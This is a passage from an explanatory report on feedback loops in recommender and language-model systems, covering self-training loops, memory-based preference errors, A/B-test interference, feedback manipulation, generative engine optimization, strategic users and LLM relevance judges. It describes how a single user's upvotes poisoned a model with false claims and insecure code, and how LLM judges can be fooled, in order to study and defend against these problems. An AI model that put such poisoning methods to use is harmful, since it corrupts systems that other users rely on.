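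How often the simulated users followed recommendations mainly affected how wide their range of items was at the start, not how it changed later. This suggests that some of the narrowing came from the users themselves. When they chose without the recommender, 80% of the items they considered were popular with everyone or already familiar to them.

Changes inside a model may also have little effect on what users see. Recommenders often represent each user as a list of numbers, called an embedding. If everyone's embedding moves towards popular films, users can appear to be converging even though the differences between them remain. *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback* (Medepalli, 2026) uses a public set of film ratings to separate this shared shift from a real loss of differences between users. At realistic settings, users' embeddings became slightly more alike, but no measure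 of the recommendations reflected this. The study is a preprint by an independent researcher, so it is weak evidence that the effect is harmless, but it is a good reason to check the recommendations themselves.

### Language models trained on their own recommendations

A language model can add false information to the feedback loop as well as narrow it. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) studied three recommenders that use language models. One invents interactions with items that nobody has tried, another writes profiles of users and items, and the third recommends items directly. The data covered films from MovieLens, books from Amazon and businesses from Yelp.

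The researchers trained each system on data from before a cutoff date and divided the later data into five periods. In each period, the system recommended as many items to each active user as that person had consumed. The researchers added these recommendations to the log as if the user had consumed them, then retrained the system before the next period. In a second version, they replaced half of the added recommendations with the user's real choices. For someone who watched 20 films in a period, they would add 20 recommended films to the log in the first version, and ten recommended films and ten the person had actually watched in the second.

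They measured bias partly by the popularity gap, which is the average popularity of the recommended items minus that of the items users consumed. They measured hallucination by counting generated details and items that didn't match the records, and by checking how often two identical runs disagreed.

The profile writer gave the wrong occupation for 93% of MovieLens users. It labelled many of them film critics, an occupation that doesn't appear in the data. The high error rate isn't surprising, because nobody could reliably guess a person's job from the films they watch. But the system then trained on these guesses, and the error rate stayed above 93% in later periods. Between 4% and 13% of the direct recommender's suggestions weren't in the catalogue.

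The first two systems favoured popular items more than users did. The direct recommender didn't, possibly because its invented titles made its suggestions look more varied. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that off-the-shelf language models often favour popular items less than older recommenders do, but can also amplify the bias.

Park and colleagues also measured the direct recommender's recall, the share of items users really went on to consume that it had recommended. On MovieLens, recall changed over the five periods as follows:

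| | All new entries from recommendations | Half from users' real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Change in recall | Down by up to 6.19% | Up 23.74% |
| Users for whom the model gave most weight to an item it had added | 86–92% | 45–65% |

Bias and hallucination also persisted when half of the new entries were real, though generally at lower levels.

Park and colleagues describe the version without real choices as a stress test. Its simulated users accept every recommendation, so the log records no reactions. For such a test, a loss of about 6% after five periods is fairly small. The rise in the other version shows that real choices help, but the researchers didn't test a version in which all new entries were real, so we can't tell whether the recommended half added to the gain or reduced it.

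The bottom row of the table is weaker evidence of self-reinforcement than it looks, because the model may simply give most weight to recent items, whoever chose them. If so, replacing half of the recent recommendations with real choices would cut 86–92% to 43–46%, near the bottom of the range that Park and colleagues found. The direct recommender was also built on OPT-6.7B, an open model from 2022. The researchers found similar kinds of bias and error when they used newer models to generate the profiles and other content.

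*LLM Biases* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that the long-run variety of recommendations depends on what share of the data comes from users' own choices rather than choices they delegate to agents. If people increasingly let agents shop for them, real logs will more closely resemble the stress test.

### Reactions that become stored tastes

An agent that keeps notes on its users can create a loop without any retraining. Suppose three of the five hotels the agent first lists have a gym, and a traveller who never exercises books one of them for its price. The agent writes "likes hotels with a gym" in its notes. On the next trip it lists only hotels with gyms, so the traveller books another one, and the agent takes this as confirmation. Hotels without gyms are now in the same position as item B.

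The booking log could reveal the mistake if it recorded all the hotels on offer, but the note leaves them out. Some systems summarise further. MARS, a recommender described in *KVUse* (2026), keeps raw events, short statements of preference drawn from them, and a paragraph that summarises the statements. A language model adds, merges, strengthens or deletes statements, and the system rewrites the paragraph after every five changes. A hotel booked for its price may then become part of a general description of the traveller.

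*Seeing and Reflecting* (2026) warns that simply adding past interactions to an agent's memory can amplify false signs of preference and make its picture of the user drift. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five language models with three memory systems on artificial conversations in which users expressed a misconception. The models agreed with users' mistakes more often when they used a memory system than when they reread the earlier chat. Extracting notes from the conversation contributed substantially to the problem. These tests concern beliefs about facts, but notes about tastes could lose context in the same way.

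An agent could avoid some of these errors by storing what it offered alongside what the user chose. *LoopMemGR* (2026) does something similar by recording the system's recommendations and their outcomes across requests. The agent could also explore by ignoring a note on, say, one request in twenty. If the traveller often chose a hotel without a gym on those occasions, the agent could delete the note. Unlike an ordinary ranker, it could also ask whether the traveller wants a gym.

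### Loops that improve recommendations

Repeated feedback can also correct mistakes. In *Agentic Feedback Loop Modeling Improves Recommendation and User Simulation*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paired a recommendation agent with an agent that simulated the user. The recommendation agent suggested an item and gave a reason, and the simulated user accepted it or explained why not. Both agents stored the exchange in memory before trying again, for up to four rounds.

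The researchers tested the pair on music, games and films. The recommendation agent was given a list of 20 items and had to pick the one that a real person chose next. Across the recommenders they tried, the exchange improved accuracy by an average of 11.52% over the recommendation agent alone. The simulated user also became 21.12% better at predicting which items the real person had chosen. On the music data, later rounds included more of the less popular artists, and the recommendation agent's accuracy kept rising, though by less each round.

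The tests were small. With one standard recommender, the published percentages correspond to about 169 correct answers out of 417, compared with 156 for the recommendation agent alone. Unlike the loop in *EchoTrace*, this one did not use anything the agents wrote as training data. Both agents could consult models the researchers had trained on real people's choices. Without those models, accuracy on the film data fell from 43% to 21%, so conversation between the agents could not replace data from real users.

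Live systems can bring in such evidence by learning from what people ask for themselves. *Bridging Passive and Active* (2026) describes a service that suggests questions for starting a conversation. A model trained only on clicks learns about the questions it already suggests, so the researchers added queries that users had typed. In an A/B test, the number of different suggestions shown rose by 30.65%, use of the feature by 0.54%, and users' active days by 0.04%. The researchers call the last figure highly significant for such a large service. But it amounts to only four extra active days per 10,000, so the narrower suggestions had apparently not driven many people away.

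*Shape Your Feed* (2026) also lets users say what they want, through short replies that a language model writes based on what they are viewing. In a live test lasting several months in the United States and Canada, users saw less content they disliked and explored new interests more. On a short-video platform with billions of users, *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) used one language model to propose new interests and another, trained on user feedback, to help choose among them. Its recommendations were more novel and higher in quality than those of existing models, including some designed for exploration but trained on the platform's past behaviour.

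These systems did well when they had information that their own past choices couldn't supply, such as typed requests or a language model's general knowledge. It also matters whether users can refuse a recommendation and whether the system records the refusal. Kuaishou's recommender did better when it learned from reactions to its own choices, but new videos lost views when the recommender handled every request. A system that learns from its own recommendations can therefore improve results for viewers while collecting little data on new videos.

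### Why an ordinary A/B test could miss the damage

A test that gives half of an operator's users a greedy system and the other half one that explores can miss the damage, because both systems usually train on the same log. If exploration reveals that B is a good item, the greedy system learns this too and starts showing B to its own users. The test could then show no difference, even though the greedy system would have remained stuck without the shared data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes this interference, known as symbiosis bias.

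*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes weighting the shared data so that each system trains on the mix it would have collected if it had served every user. But no weighting can recover reactions to items that a system would never have shown. A cleaner test would separate the data and the items as well as the users. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes part of such a design, in which 5% of users explore 5% of the items, so that each item gets about as much attention as it would in a full launch.

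An operator could settle the question by creating several such groups and starting them all with the same model. In half of the groups, the system would always show the items it currently ranks highest. In the others, it would pick items at random for 2% of showings. Each system would retrain only on its own group's log for several months. The operator would then show random items from each group's catalogue to people outside the experiment and compare how well the systems predicted their reactions. If the systems without random showings became steadily worse at predicting these reactions, while still predicting clicks on their own recommendations well, their recommendations would have spoiled their data.

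The operator would also need to let both kinds of system serve new users and later ask those users how satisfied they were, because better predictions may not noticeably improve recommendations. With a large catalogue, the greedy systems might misjudge thousands of items and still satisfy nearly everyone. Exploration would then mainly benefit the hotels and video makers that the greedy systems had stopped showing.

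## Whether outsiders can steer a system through its feedback

Outsiders can distort a recommender's log, as can the recommender's own choices. A rival might pay for false thumbs-down on a hotel, while the hotel's owner might rewrite the listing to win more clicks. A traveller might skip a hotel video they would enjoy because they don't want twenty more like it. A shopping agent might click on rooms for somebody who never sees the page. Only the rival is dishonest, but the operator may misread the feedback in each case.

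### A hundred votes in a million messages

False votes have more effect when few people vote. At the reaction rate of Meta's chatbot, about 0.1%, a million messages yield 1,000 genuine hearts. If a group adds 100 hearts, it supplies about 9% of the 1,100 total, although it sent only one message in 10,000. Someone who puts a heart on every reply has a thousand times the influence per message of a typical user.

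A large operator's overall feedback is harder to distort. If an attacker added 100 false hearts to the 100,000 that Meta collected, they would make up about 0.1% of the total. But attackers seldom want to change the average. If only five of the genuine hearts were on replies about a certain hotel, an attacker who added 100 false ones there would account for 95% of the feedback on it.

### Planting false claims with upvotes

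In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a model for everybody. Their attacker can choose what to ask and how to rate the reply, but can't write the reply or edit the training data directly. The attacker therefore has to get the model to produce a false claim some of the time, and upvotes the reply when it does. The operator later trains the model on these votes along with everyone else's.

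The researchers simulated this by training Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated replies. Of these, 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection that stood in for honest feedback. The table shows how often the trained model produced the planted content.

| Planted content | Choosing between two options | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | From 5% to 65% | No clear effect |
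| False financial news | From 34% to 81% | No clear effect |
| Code that skips a security check | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a general test hardly changed, so an operator who checked only that score would have noticed nothing.

People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so the last column matters more. In those answers, the model used what it had already learned about animals and markets. Even when the researchers raised the attacker's share to half of 10,000 examples, the planted content appeared in only 16% of free answers. The insecure code needed far fewer votes, probably because the model could already write it. This suggests that an attacker could more easily tilt the hotel agent's choice between two real hotels than get it to treat a nonexistent hotel as real.

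Adding honest feedback gave less protection than one might expect. With 100 false examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest votes on other subjects don't counteract the false claim. If so, an operator needs honest votes on the same subject, but has few of them for most hotels.

Hillel and colleagues say the attack works about as well with a second training method, but the figures they give are much lower, at 11% for choices between two options and 5% for free-form answers. They trained the model directly on votes, so the experiment doesn't show how much a reward model and a separate safety reward, like those Meta used, would weaken the attack. Commercial systems may have other safeguards that outsiders can't test.

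### Facebook's points for comments

Sellers and creators can influence a system without false votes by changing what they publish to suit its metric. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the point system behind this ranking, based on internal documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected.

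Facebook's ranking could give an angry comment as much weight as a kind one. A BuzzFeed post about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook counted all of them as significant, they added as much to the post's score as 480,000 likes, before multipliers. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

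A Facebook report from April 2019 contains the clearest sign that creators changed what they wrote. A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but that "you use what works".

These are the creators' own accounts, and a party has reason to blame Facebook for its own tone. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) reports an outside analysis by the tracking company NewsWhip, which found that articles on divisive topics had risen. This rise doesn't show that publishers changed what they wrote, because the ranking alone can promote angry articles that already exist. A Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, but the parties had claimed much less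 than that.

Facebook's data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted people would keep resharing. The company did this for civic and health content in spring 2020, after the change reduced the spread of false content in early tests. But according to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it substantially lowered "meaningful social interactions", the metric it was meant to repair.

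### Articles written for AI search

Sellers compete to appear in AI search answers because few readers click through to the sources. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked one of its sources, while 15% clicked an ordinary result when there was no summary. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or changing web pages so that AI search engines cite them.

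Much of the standard advice on GEO doesn't seem to work. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, analysed 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions got 18% more citations than pages without one. But compared with other pages on the same website, they got 3% fewer, which was not a significant difference. Popular websites just use these blocks more often. Pages that closely matched the questions people ask were also cited more. This was only an association, but it makes sense, because the engines first search for pages that match the question.

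Wording a page to match what users search for can help them. A hotel that writes "quiet rooms near the station" on its page is easier to find, which benefits both the hotel and its guests if the rooms are quiet. The same technique also works for a company that pays for praise.

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a network that sells such praise in China. They ordered two articles promoting a company that didn't exist, saw which accounts published them, and searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients. They collected the articles of 1,985 accounts on three platforms and classified 466,357 as paid promotion. The accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but on Bilibili, the main platform studied, they had a median of nine followers. Between 2024 and 2025, ranked lists of products grew from 16% to 57% of the promotional articles on the network's core Bilibili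 accounts. These lists typically take a buyer's question as their title and rank the client first.

The researchers then asked nine AI assistants the questions that the articles targeted. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages will be genuine coverage. Neither figure applies to AI search in general, because the network had chosen these questions. The assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in the same categories in 68%, but this doesn't show how often they would have named the clients without the articles.

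When asked to rank makers of road bikes, Baidu's assistant twice described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens", with a client of the network as king. Of the 98 references behind those answers, 51 mentioned the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

These articles influence the assistant before any user has reacted. If people then buy the bike, a system that learns from purchases will recommend it more. AI search engines have few sources in common, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), so sellers have no single ranking to game. Even so, all nine assistants cited the network's articles.

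### Listeners who train the algorithm

Ordinary users adapt too, usually to get better recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. The 657 people in the final sample listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some of them that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no new information. In fact the player picked every song at random, so people's beliefs about the algorithm could affect their behaviour but not the songs they heard.

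People who thought likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. The listening-time group also rated about three fewer songs than people who were given no new information, although the listening-time instructions didn't mention ratings. The researchers also told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. These people rated 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped three more within the songs' first five seconds, apparently giving up some listening to teach the algorithm faster.

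In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing such things on real platforms. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely between runs. Some people avoid liking songs they enjoy so they don't get too many similar ones. One participant hated a song by Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk.

Recommenders usually rely on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they like. A user who thinks ahead makes a different calculation:

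value of a click = enjoyment now + expected change in later recommendations

Suppose a user would get 1 point of enjoyment from a hotel video but expects a click to bring ten more hotel videos, each 0.3 points worse than what they would otherwise see. The click is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so they skip a video they would like. For the punk fan, a thumbs-up might be worth −1 + 3 = 2, so they would give one to something they don't enjoy.

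If the operator changed the system so that each click affected only two later recommendations, the values would be 0.4 and −0.4, and both people would reverse their behaviour even though their tastes and the items had not changed. An A/B test of two algorithms can therefore show a difference in clicks that is unrelated to which one recommends better items. Cen and colleagues point out that users may even click "like" more often because the recommendations are worse and they are trying to correct them.

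Strategic feedback still contains information. The thumbs-up for Blink-182 was an accurate request for punk, and it would mislead only a system that treated it as a sign that the user liked the song. The experiment can't show how many people behave this way or whether it gets them better music. Real platforms also seldom explain what they track.

Some users act together. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research on TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to influence other people's feeds and resist the suppression of marginalised identities. The effects of such collective action could last after it ends. In a field experiment described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good. Its recommender learned from how users responded, and their feeds stayed different after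 the campaign ended.

### When the shopper is a program

If a person sends a shopping agent to a travel site, the site may log the agent's clicks as the person's. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) examines what such agents choose in an artificial shop. According to the summary in *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026), the agents responded systematically to price, ratings, reviews, position on the page and the platform's endorsements, and different models made quite different choices.

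Even a small share of agents could distort the log, because people often browse while an agent usually has instructions to buy. Suppose a site gets 9,500 visits from people and 500 from agents. Of the people, 380 (4%) book Hotel A and another 380 book Hotel B. All 500 agents book, and 400 of them (80%) choose A because it has the site's badge.

| | Hotel A | Hotel B |
|---|---|---|
| Booked by people | 380 | 380 |
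| Booked by agents | 400 | 100 |
| Total | 780 | 480 |

Agents make 5% of the visits but 40% of the bookings, and their preference for hotel A's badge makes it look far more popular than the other hotel, although people like the two equally. If the agents' developer released a version that ignored badges, A's lead could vanish overnight. The operator can't simply delete the agents' bookings, because real travellers paid for them and will stay in the rooms. A rating left after the stay would still be a person's opinion, even if an agent made the booking.

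Agents also make the correction for position bias less accurate. An operator might give a person's click near the bottom of a page triple weight, but an agent can read the whole page, so the same weighting would count its choice three times. Position still affects what agents choose, so the operator would have to measure the effect separately for each widely used model. That requires recognising the agents, which is difficult when they use a person's own browser and account.

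### What defences cost honest users

Most defences reduce the weight of suspicious feedback, but honest people with unusual habits can also look suspicious. The simplest defence is a rate limit. Suppose an operator counts at most two hearts per account each week. An attacker who gives 20 hearts from each of five accounts drops from 100 counted hearts to 10, but one who spreads 100 hearts evenly across 100 accounts loses none. The limit can also affect honest users. If 20 loyal users who write in a small language give ten hearts each in a week, while 10,000 users of a large language give one each, the limit cuts the small language's share of all hearts from 2% to 0.4%.

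An operator can also give more weight to accounts it trusts, such as old ones or those whose votes usually agree with other people's. New fake accounts then have almost no influence. But if 95 guests praise a hotel and five wheelchair users complain about the steps at the entrance, a system that rewards agreement gives the least weight to the only people who reported the problem. Cen and colleagues cite theoretical work in which users exaggerate how their tastes differ from other people's, which particularly affects minorities. A system that rewards agreement would treat those users as even less trustworthy.

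Anomaly detection flags patterns that honest users rarely produce. Tang and colleagues flagged accounts that promoted several clients, shared copied titles or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. In a check of 72 accounts, about 92% of the flagged ones belonged to the network. But the method also caught 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles, and a similar rule for votes might catch the TikTok campaigners.

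Such a method is also less precise on a whole platform, where honest accounts greatly outnumber fake ones. If 1,000 of a million accounts are fake, a detector that catches 92% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag 920 fake accounts and 9,990 honest ones.

Detectors that examine text have similar trouble. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise pages written for AI search, and it flagged 8.9% of 10,095 pages from real search results. On test pages that nobody had optimised, its false-alarm rate differed by about 11 percentage points between AI-written and human-written text, so it must wrongly flag at least about 11% of one kind. Most of the wrongly flagged pages seem to come from honest people who write with AI. The flagged share rose from 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024 to 16.4% of those last modified in 2026, but part of that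 rise may come from the spread of AI writing.

Waiting before using feedback gives the operator time to find fake accounts and compare votes with later events, such as refunds, but it also delays honest warnings. If a hotel's lift breaks, the first guest to report it may be the only one for weeks who needs the lift. While that report is held back, the agent keeps recommending the hotel to others who can't use the stairs. Patient attackers lose little from the delay, because they can prepare their accounts months ahead.

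Stronger defences may also lower the quality of content. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) uses a theoretical model of creators who can attract users with tricks or with better content. In that model, average quality falls as the metric becomes harder to game. One model is too little evidence to design a platform around, but operators could check whether quality improves after they tighten a metric.

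Checking how votes changed the model is fairer to unusual users than judging the voters. Before a release, an operator could compare the old and new models on subjects where votes had suddenly increased, and have people check any changed answers against reliable sources. This would probably catch a planted claim about the stock market. It would help less against votes that shift the agent's recommendation from one decent hotel to another, because that choice can't be checked against a source.

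### The evidence that operators hold

Tang and colleagues documented real manipulation of the sources that AI assistants read, but not of user feedback. They didn't measure whether anyone bought the products. Hillel and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment, so their results can't show how often people try to plant claims in deployed systems or how often they succeed.

Operators could publish much of the missing evidence: the share of votes they reject as false, how many of those prove honest on review, and whether including the rejected votes in training changes the model's behaviour. They could also have staff with ordinary accounts try to plant a harmless invention, such as a fictional animal, in a copy of the model that is never released, with all the usual defences on. Varying the number of accounts and votes would show how many it takes to change the model's free-form answers. Operators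 could run the same defences on feedback from known honest users, including speakers of small languages and people with disabilities, and count how many of their votes they reject.

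## Whether language models can stand in for users as judges

Real feedback is scarce, slow and open to abuse, so operators increasingly use a language model to predict what a user would have said. The model may judge whether a search result answers a query, estimate from a log whether a user left satisfied, or simulate the user from start to finish. Because the model doesn't use the products or services itself, its verdict is a prediction about people, and operators can check its accuracy only by comparing it with what people say and do. Researchers have made this comparison most thoroughly for search results.

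### Labels for search results

Search companies compare and train ranking systems using relevance labels, which record whether a document is useful for a given query. The best judge is the person who typed the query, but few searchers will label results, so companies pay other people to do it. These labellers sometimes misunderstand what the searcher wanted. If they don't realise that a query was meant to reach one particular website, for example, they will rate that site too low, and buying more labels from the same people won't correct the error.

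*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft's search engine, Bing, instead used a language model to label results in bulk. Bing first collected careful "gold" labels from people judging results for their own searches. This gold set contained about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher had preferred one to the other. Bing then tried various prompts on the model and kept the one that best reproduced the gold labels. The table compares each kind of labeller with Bing's typical crowd workers.

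| Labeller | Accuracy | Cost | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 | 1/15 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 | 1/100 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 |

Employees cost 160 times as much as the model and agreed with searchers less often than it did. But Microsoft is reporting on its own product and gives only relative accuracy, so outsiders can't tell how often the model was wrong. The gold set also described what each searcher needed. Thomas and colleagues expect the model to be less accurate on ordinary queries, which have no such description and can be ambiguous. For example, someone who asks for a "quiet" hotel might want one far from a main road or one without a bar.

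They also ran a public test on 3,000 query–document pairs from TREC-Robust, a collection whose assessors wrote the queries and labelled the documents themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The best of 32 prompts reached 0.64 and the worst 0.20. For comparison, two groups of trained human assessors in an older study had a κ of 0.52. Asking the model to score topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall score raised κ by 0.21 on average. Telling the model that it was a search quality rater lowered κ by 0.04, and asking it to imagine five raters lowered it by 0.13.

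Small changes in wording also mattered. When the researchers paraphrased the best prompt in 42 ways, κ ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and they saw no obvious reason why some versions did better. A model's measured agreement with people therefore depends partly on the prompt. Picking the best of many prompts could also exaggerate its accuracy, so the researchers repeatedly chose a paraphrase using half of the documents and tested it on the other half. The chosen paraphrase still beat the original prompt in 989 of 1,000 trials.

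One of the more impressive results needs some care. When the model called a document relevant, the assessors agreed 94% of the time, but two thirds of the documents in this sample were relevant. In the full set of labelled documents, only about 6% are. The published figures imply that the model found 79% of the relevant documents and wrongly accepted about 10% of the irrelevant ones. At those rates, the full set would give:

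relevant documents marked relevant = 0.79 × 17,412 ≈ 13,800

irrelevant documents marked relevant = 0.10 × 293,998 ≈ 29,400

Only about a third of the documents that the model marked relevant would then be relevant. The share would be higher among the top results of a good search engine, which include fewer irrelevant documents for the model to accept by mistake. But an operator that used the model to search a large collection for relevant documents would get mostly irrelevant ones.

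### Close contests

Errors in single labels matter less when an operator wants to know which of two systems is better, because many of them affect both systems equally. Researchers usually test this by ranking a set of systems twice, once with human labels and once with the model's. Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well the two rankings agree:

share of pairs in the same order = (1 + τ) ÷ 2

Thomas and colleagues found τ between 0.77 and 0.86 for 110 systems, depending on how they scored the systems, so 89% to 93% of pairs came out in the same order. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites similar values from other work, but also an experiment in which τ fell to about 0.51 among the 20 best systems. At that value, the model's labels reversed about 47 of the 190 possible pairs, compared with the 95 that random guessing would reverse on average.

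Suppose a judge's mistakes move each system's score by a point or two in either direction. A system that scores 60 will still beat one that scores 40, but systems that score 60 and 59 could easily swap places. A large archive contains many weak systems that are easy to tell from the strong ones, and these easy comparisons raise τ. Operators mostly face close comparisons, such as whether this month's hotel agent is better than last month's. The evidence is mixed, though, since Thomas and colleagues got the same top three systems from both sets of labels however they scored them.

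Language models are also worse at finding the queries on which a system fails. When Thomas and colleagues ranked queries by how badly a system had handled them, τ was only 0.42 to 0.44. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes the same pattern in a large comparison, where human and model labels ranked systems similarly overall but less similarly on individual topics.

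Whether model labels reproduce the human ranking of systems can also depend on the measure and the collection. In the same paper, model labels for Brazilian Portuguese documents reproduced the human ranking on measures that reward putting good results near the top, but not on precision at ten, the share of the first ten results that are relevant. In the TREC-Robust test, however, τ for precision at ten was fairly high, at 0.82.

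Some differences between a model's scores and human scores are not model errors, because people also disagree with one another. If two people score a page 1 and 2, a model's score of 1 is hardly a mistake. *NormasTCU* (2026), which also uses Brazilian Portuguese documents, checks how often the model's score falls within the range of the human scores, both where the assessors agreed and where they differed slightly.

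### A judge that shares the ranker's mistakes

In 2023 Charles Clarke, Laura Dietz, Ian Soboroff and other search researchers described several ways to divide labelling between people and machines. Thomas and colleagues reject two of that group's concerns, that machine labels would lower quality and be very expensive. *LLMs as Assessors* reports a later objection, that language models can't fully replace human assessors because they miss fine distinctions. Both sides have reason to worry about circularity, because language models now do much of the ranking as well as the judging.

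Suppose two rankers, A and B, each choose the right top result on 80 of 100 queries, according to the people who searched. Only B uses the same language model as the judge. The judge misreads ten of the queries, and B misreads them in the same way.

| | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
| Right according to searchers | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers that the judge rejects | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 0 | 10 |
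| Right according to the judge | 72 | 90 |

B now leads by 18 points, although searchers find the two equally good. More queries would only make the false lead look more certain. A judge from another company would help if it made different mistakes, but Thomas and colleagues warn that different models and prompts may have similar biases.

They found no sign of this problem at Bing in 2023, because the model's labels matched searchers' preferences more closely than other people's labels did. They expected this might change as language models took on more of the ranking, or as web authors started writing for the judge. The second possibility soon looked realistic. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) cites a 2024 paper, co-written by Paul Thomas, with the claim in its title that language models "can be fooled into labelling a document as relevant".

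Training on the judge's labels makes the circularity worse. Thomas and colleagues say that retraining parts of Bing's ranker on GPT-4's labels produced about six months' worth of relevance improvement at once. They don't say how Bing measured this, but by then it was using model labels for most of its offline measures, so part of the gain could have come from the ranker learning the judge's biases. When Williams and colleagues used a judge to filter examples of harmful behaviour out of a chatbot's training data, the chatbot still learned that behaviour.

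Every week, Bing has trained assessors relabel a sample of the language model's recent labels, and a team investigates any change in how often the assessors and the model disagree. Large changes are rare, and the team sides with the model as often as with the assessors. This is a good way to detect a sudden decline in the model, but a bias present from the start would produce a steady rate of disagreement and might never trigger an investigation.

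### Guessing satisfaction from a log

A relevance judge at least reads the document it labels. Some researchers would also have a language model estimate how satisfied a user was from the record of a session. Raja, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models*, say that a model can infer low satisfaction when, for example, a user clicks one item and immediately leaves, but they don't compare this inference with anything such users said.

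Suppose 1,000 people look up a pharmacy's phone number. On the old results page, 200 of them click a result and leave within seconds. Half of those have found the number, and half have given up. The other 800 stay longer and find it. A new version puts the pharmacy's own site first. Now 300 people leave within seconds, 220 of them with the number, and the other 700 stay longer and find it. The number of people who found it rose from 900 to 920, but a judge that counts every quick exit as a failure would measure a fall from 800 to 700.

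Raja and colleagues also describe asking a model why somebody didn't buy. If the model gives price as the reason, the operator gives that example less weight in training, on the grounds that the product was still relevant. Suppose forty travellers open a hotel's page and none of them books. Reducing the weight is sensible if the price put them off, but if they were put off by reviews about noise, it discounts evidence that the hotel was a poor recommendation. The log often fits both explanations, and the model can write a plausible sentence for either, so the operator would have to ask some of the travellers to find out which is right.

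Facebook's Reels model learned from users' real survey answers and still mispredicted more than a quarter of them, so we shouldn't assume without evidence that a language model with only a log and some general knowledge can judge accurately for users.

### Complaints in conversation

Chatbot users often say things that a log leaves out, and a language model can search millions of conversations for signs of dissatisfaction. The results are more useful for learning about users than for training, because many of the flags can be wrong. For example, if 100 of 1,000 follow-up messages are complaints, a classifier might catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 10% of the other 900. It would then flag 170 messages, and 90 of those, more than half, would not be complaints.

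An operator who only wants to know how common complaints are can correct for this. People read a sample of the messages to measure the classifier's error rates, and then:

share of complaints = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%

The total is correct even though most of the flags are wrong. A correct total is not enough for training, which requires identifying the bad replies. If each flag lowered the reward for the reply before it, 90 good replies would lose reward along with the 80 bad ones.

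Some messages are ambiguous even to a careful human reader. "No, nearer the station" may mean that the hotel agent ignored a request, or that the traveller saw the map and added a new requirement, in which case the first answer was fine. Either way, the operator learns that travellers care about the station. JD.com's researchers had to make this kind of judgment for most of their follow-up examples.

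### Building a simulated user

Language models can also play the user in a whole session. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo define a simulated user as a rule that takes the current state of a session and a list of recommendations and returns an action, such as clicking, passing or buying. One set of parameters describes the user's tastes, and another adds random variation. The operator scores each step, for instance with one point for a purchase, and averages the total over many simulated users:

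estimated quality of a recommender = E[ g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ ]

Here gₜ is the score at step t. The formula has the same form as F, the expected sum of recorded feedback, except that a model supplies the feedback.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes how researchers build simulated users. RecAgent gives each one a distinct personality, a memory of what it has done, and a set of possible actions, which include searching, clicking, turning the page and some social behaviour. Agent4Rec creates 1,000 simulated users from a public set of film ratings. They go through recommendations page by page, watch and rate films, decide when to leave, and answer interview questions afterwards. They can pick out films that match their assigned tastes. A useful simulator must be able to do this, but it isn't enough to show that simulated users behave like real people, who also get bored, misread things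 and change their minds.

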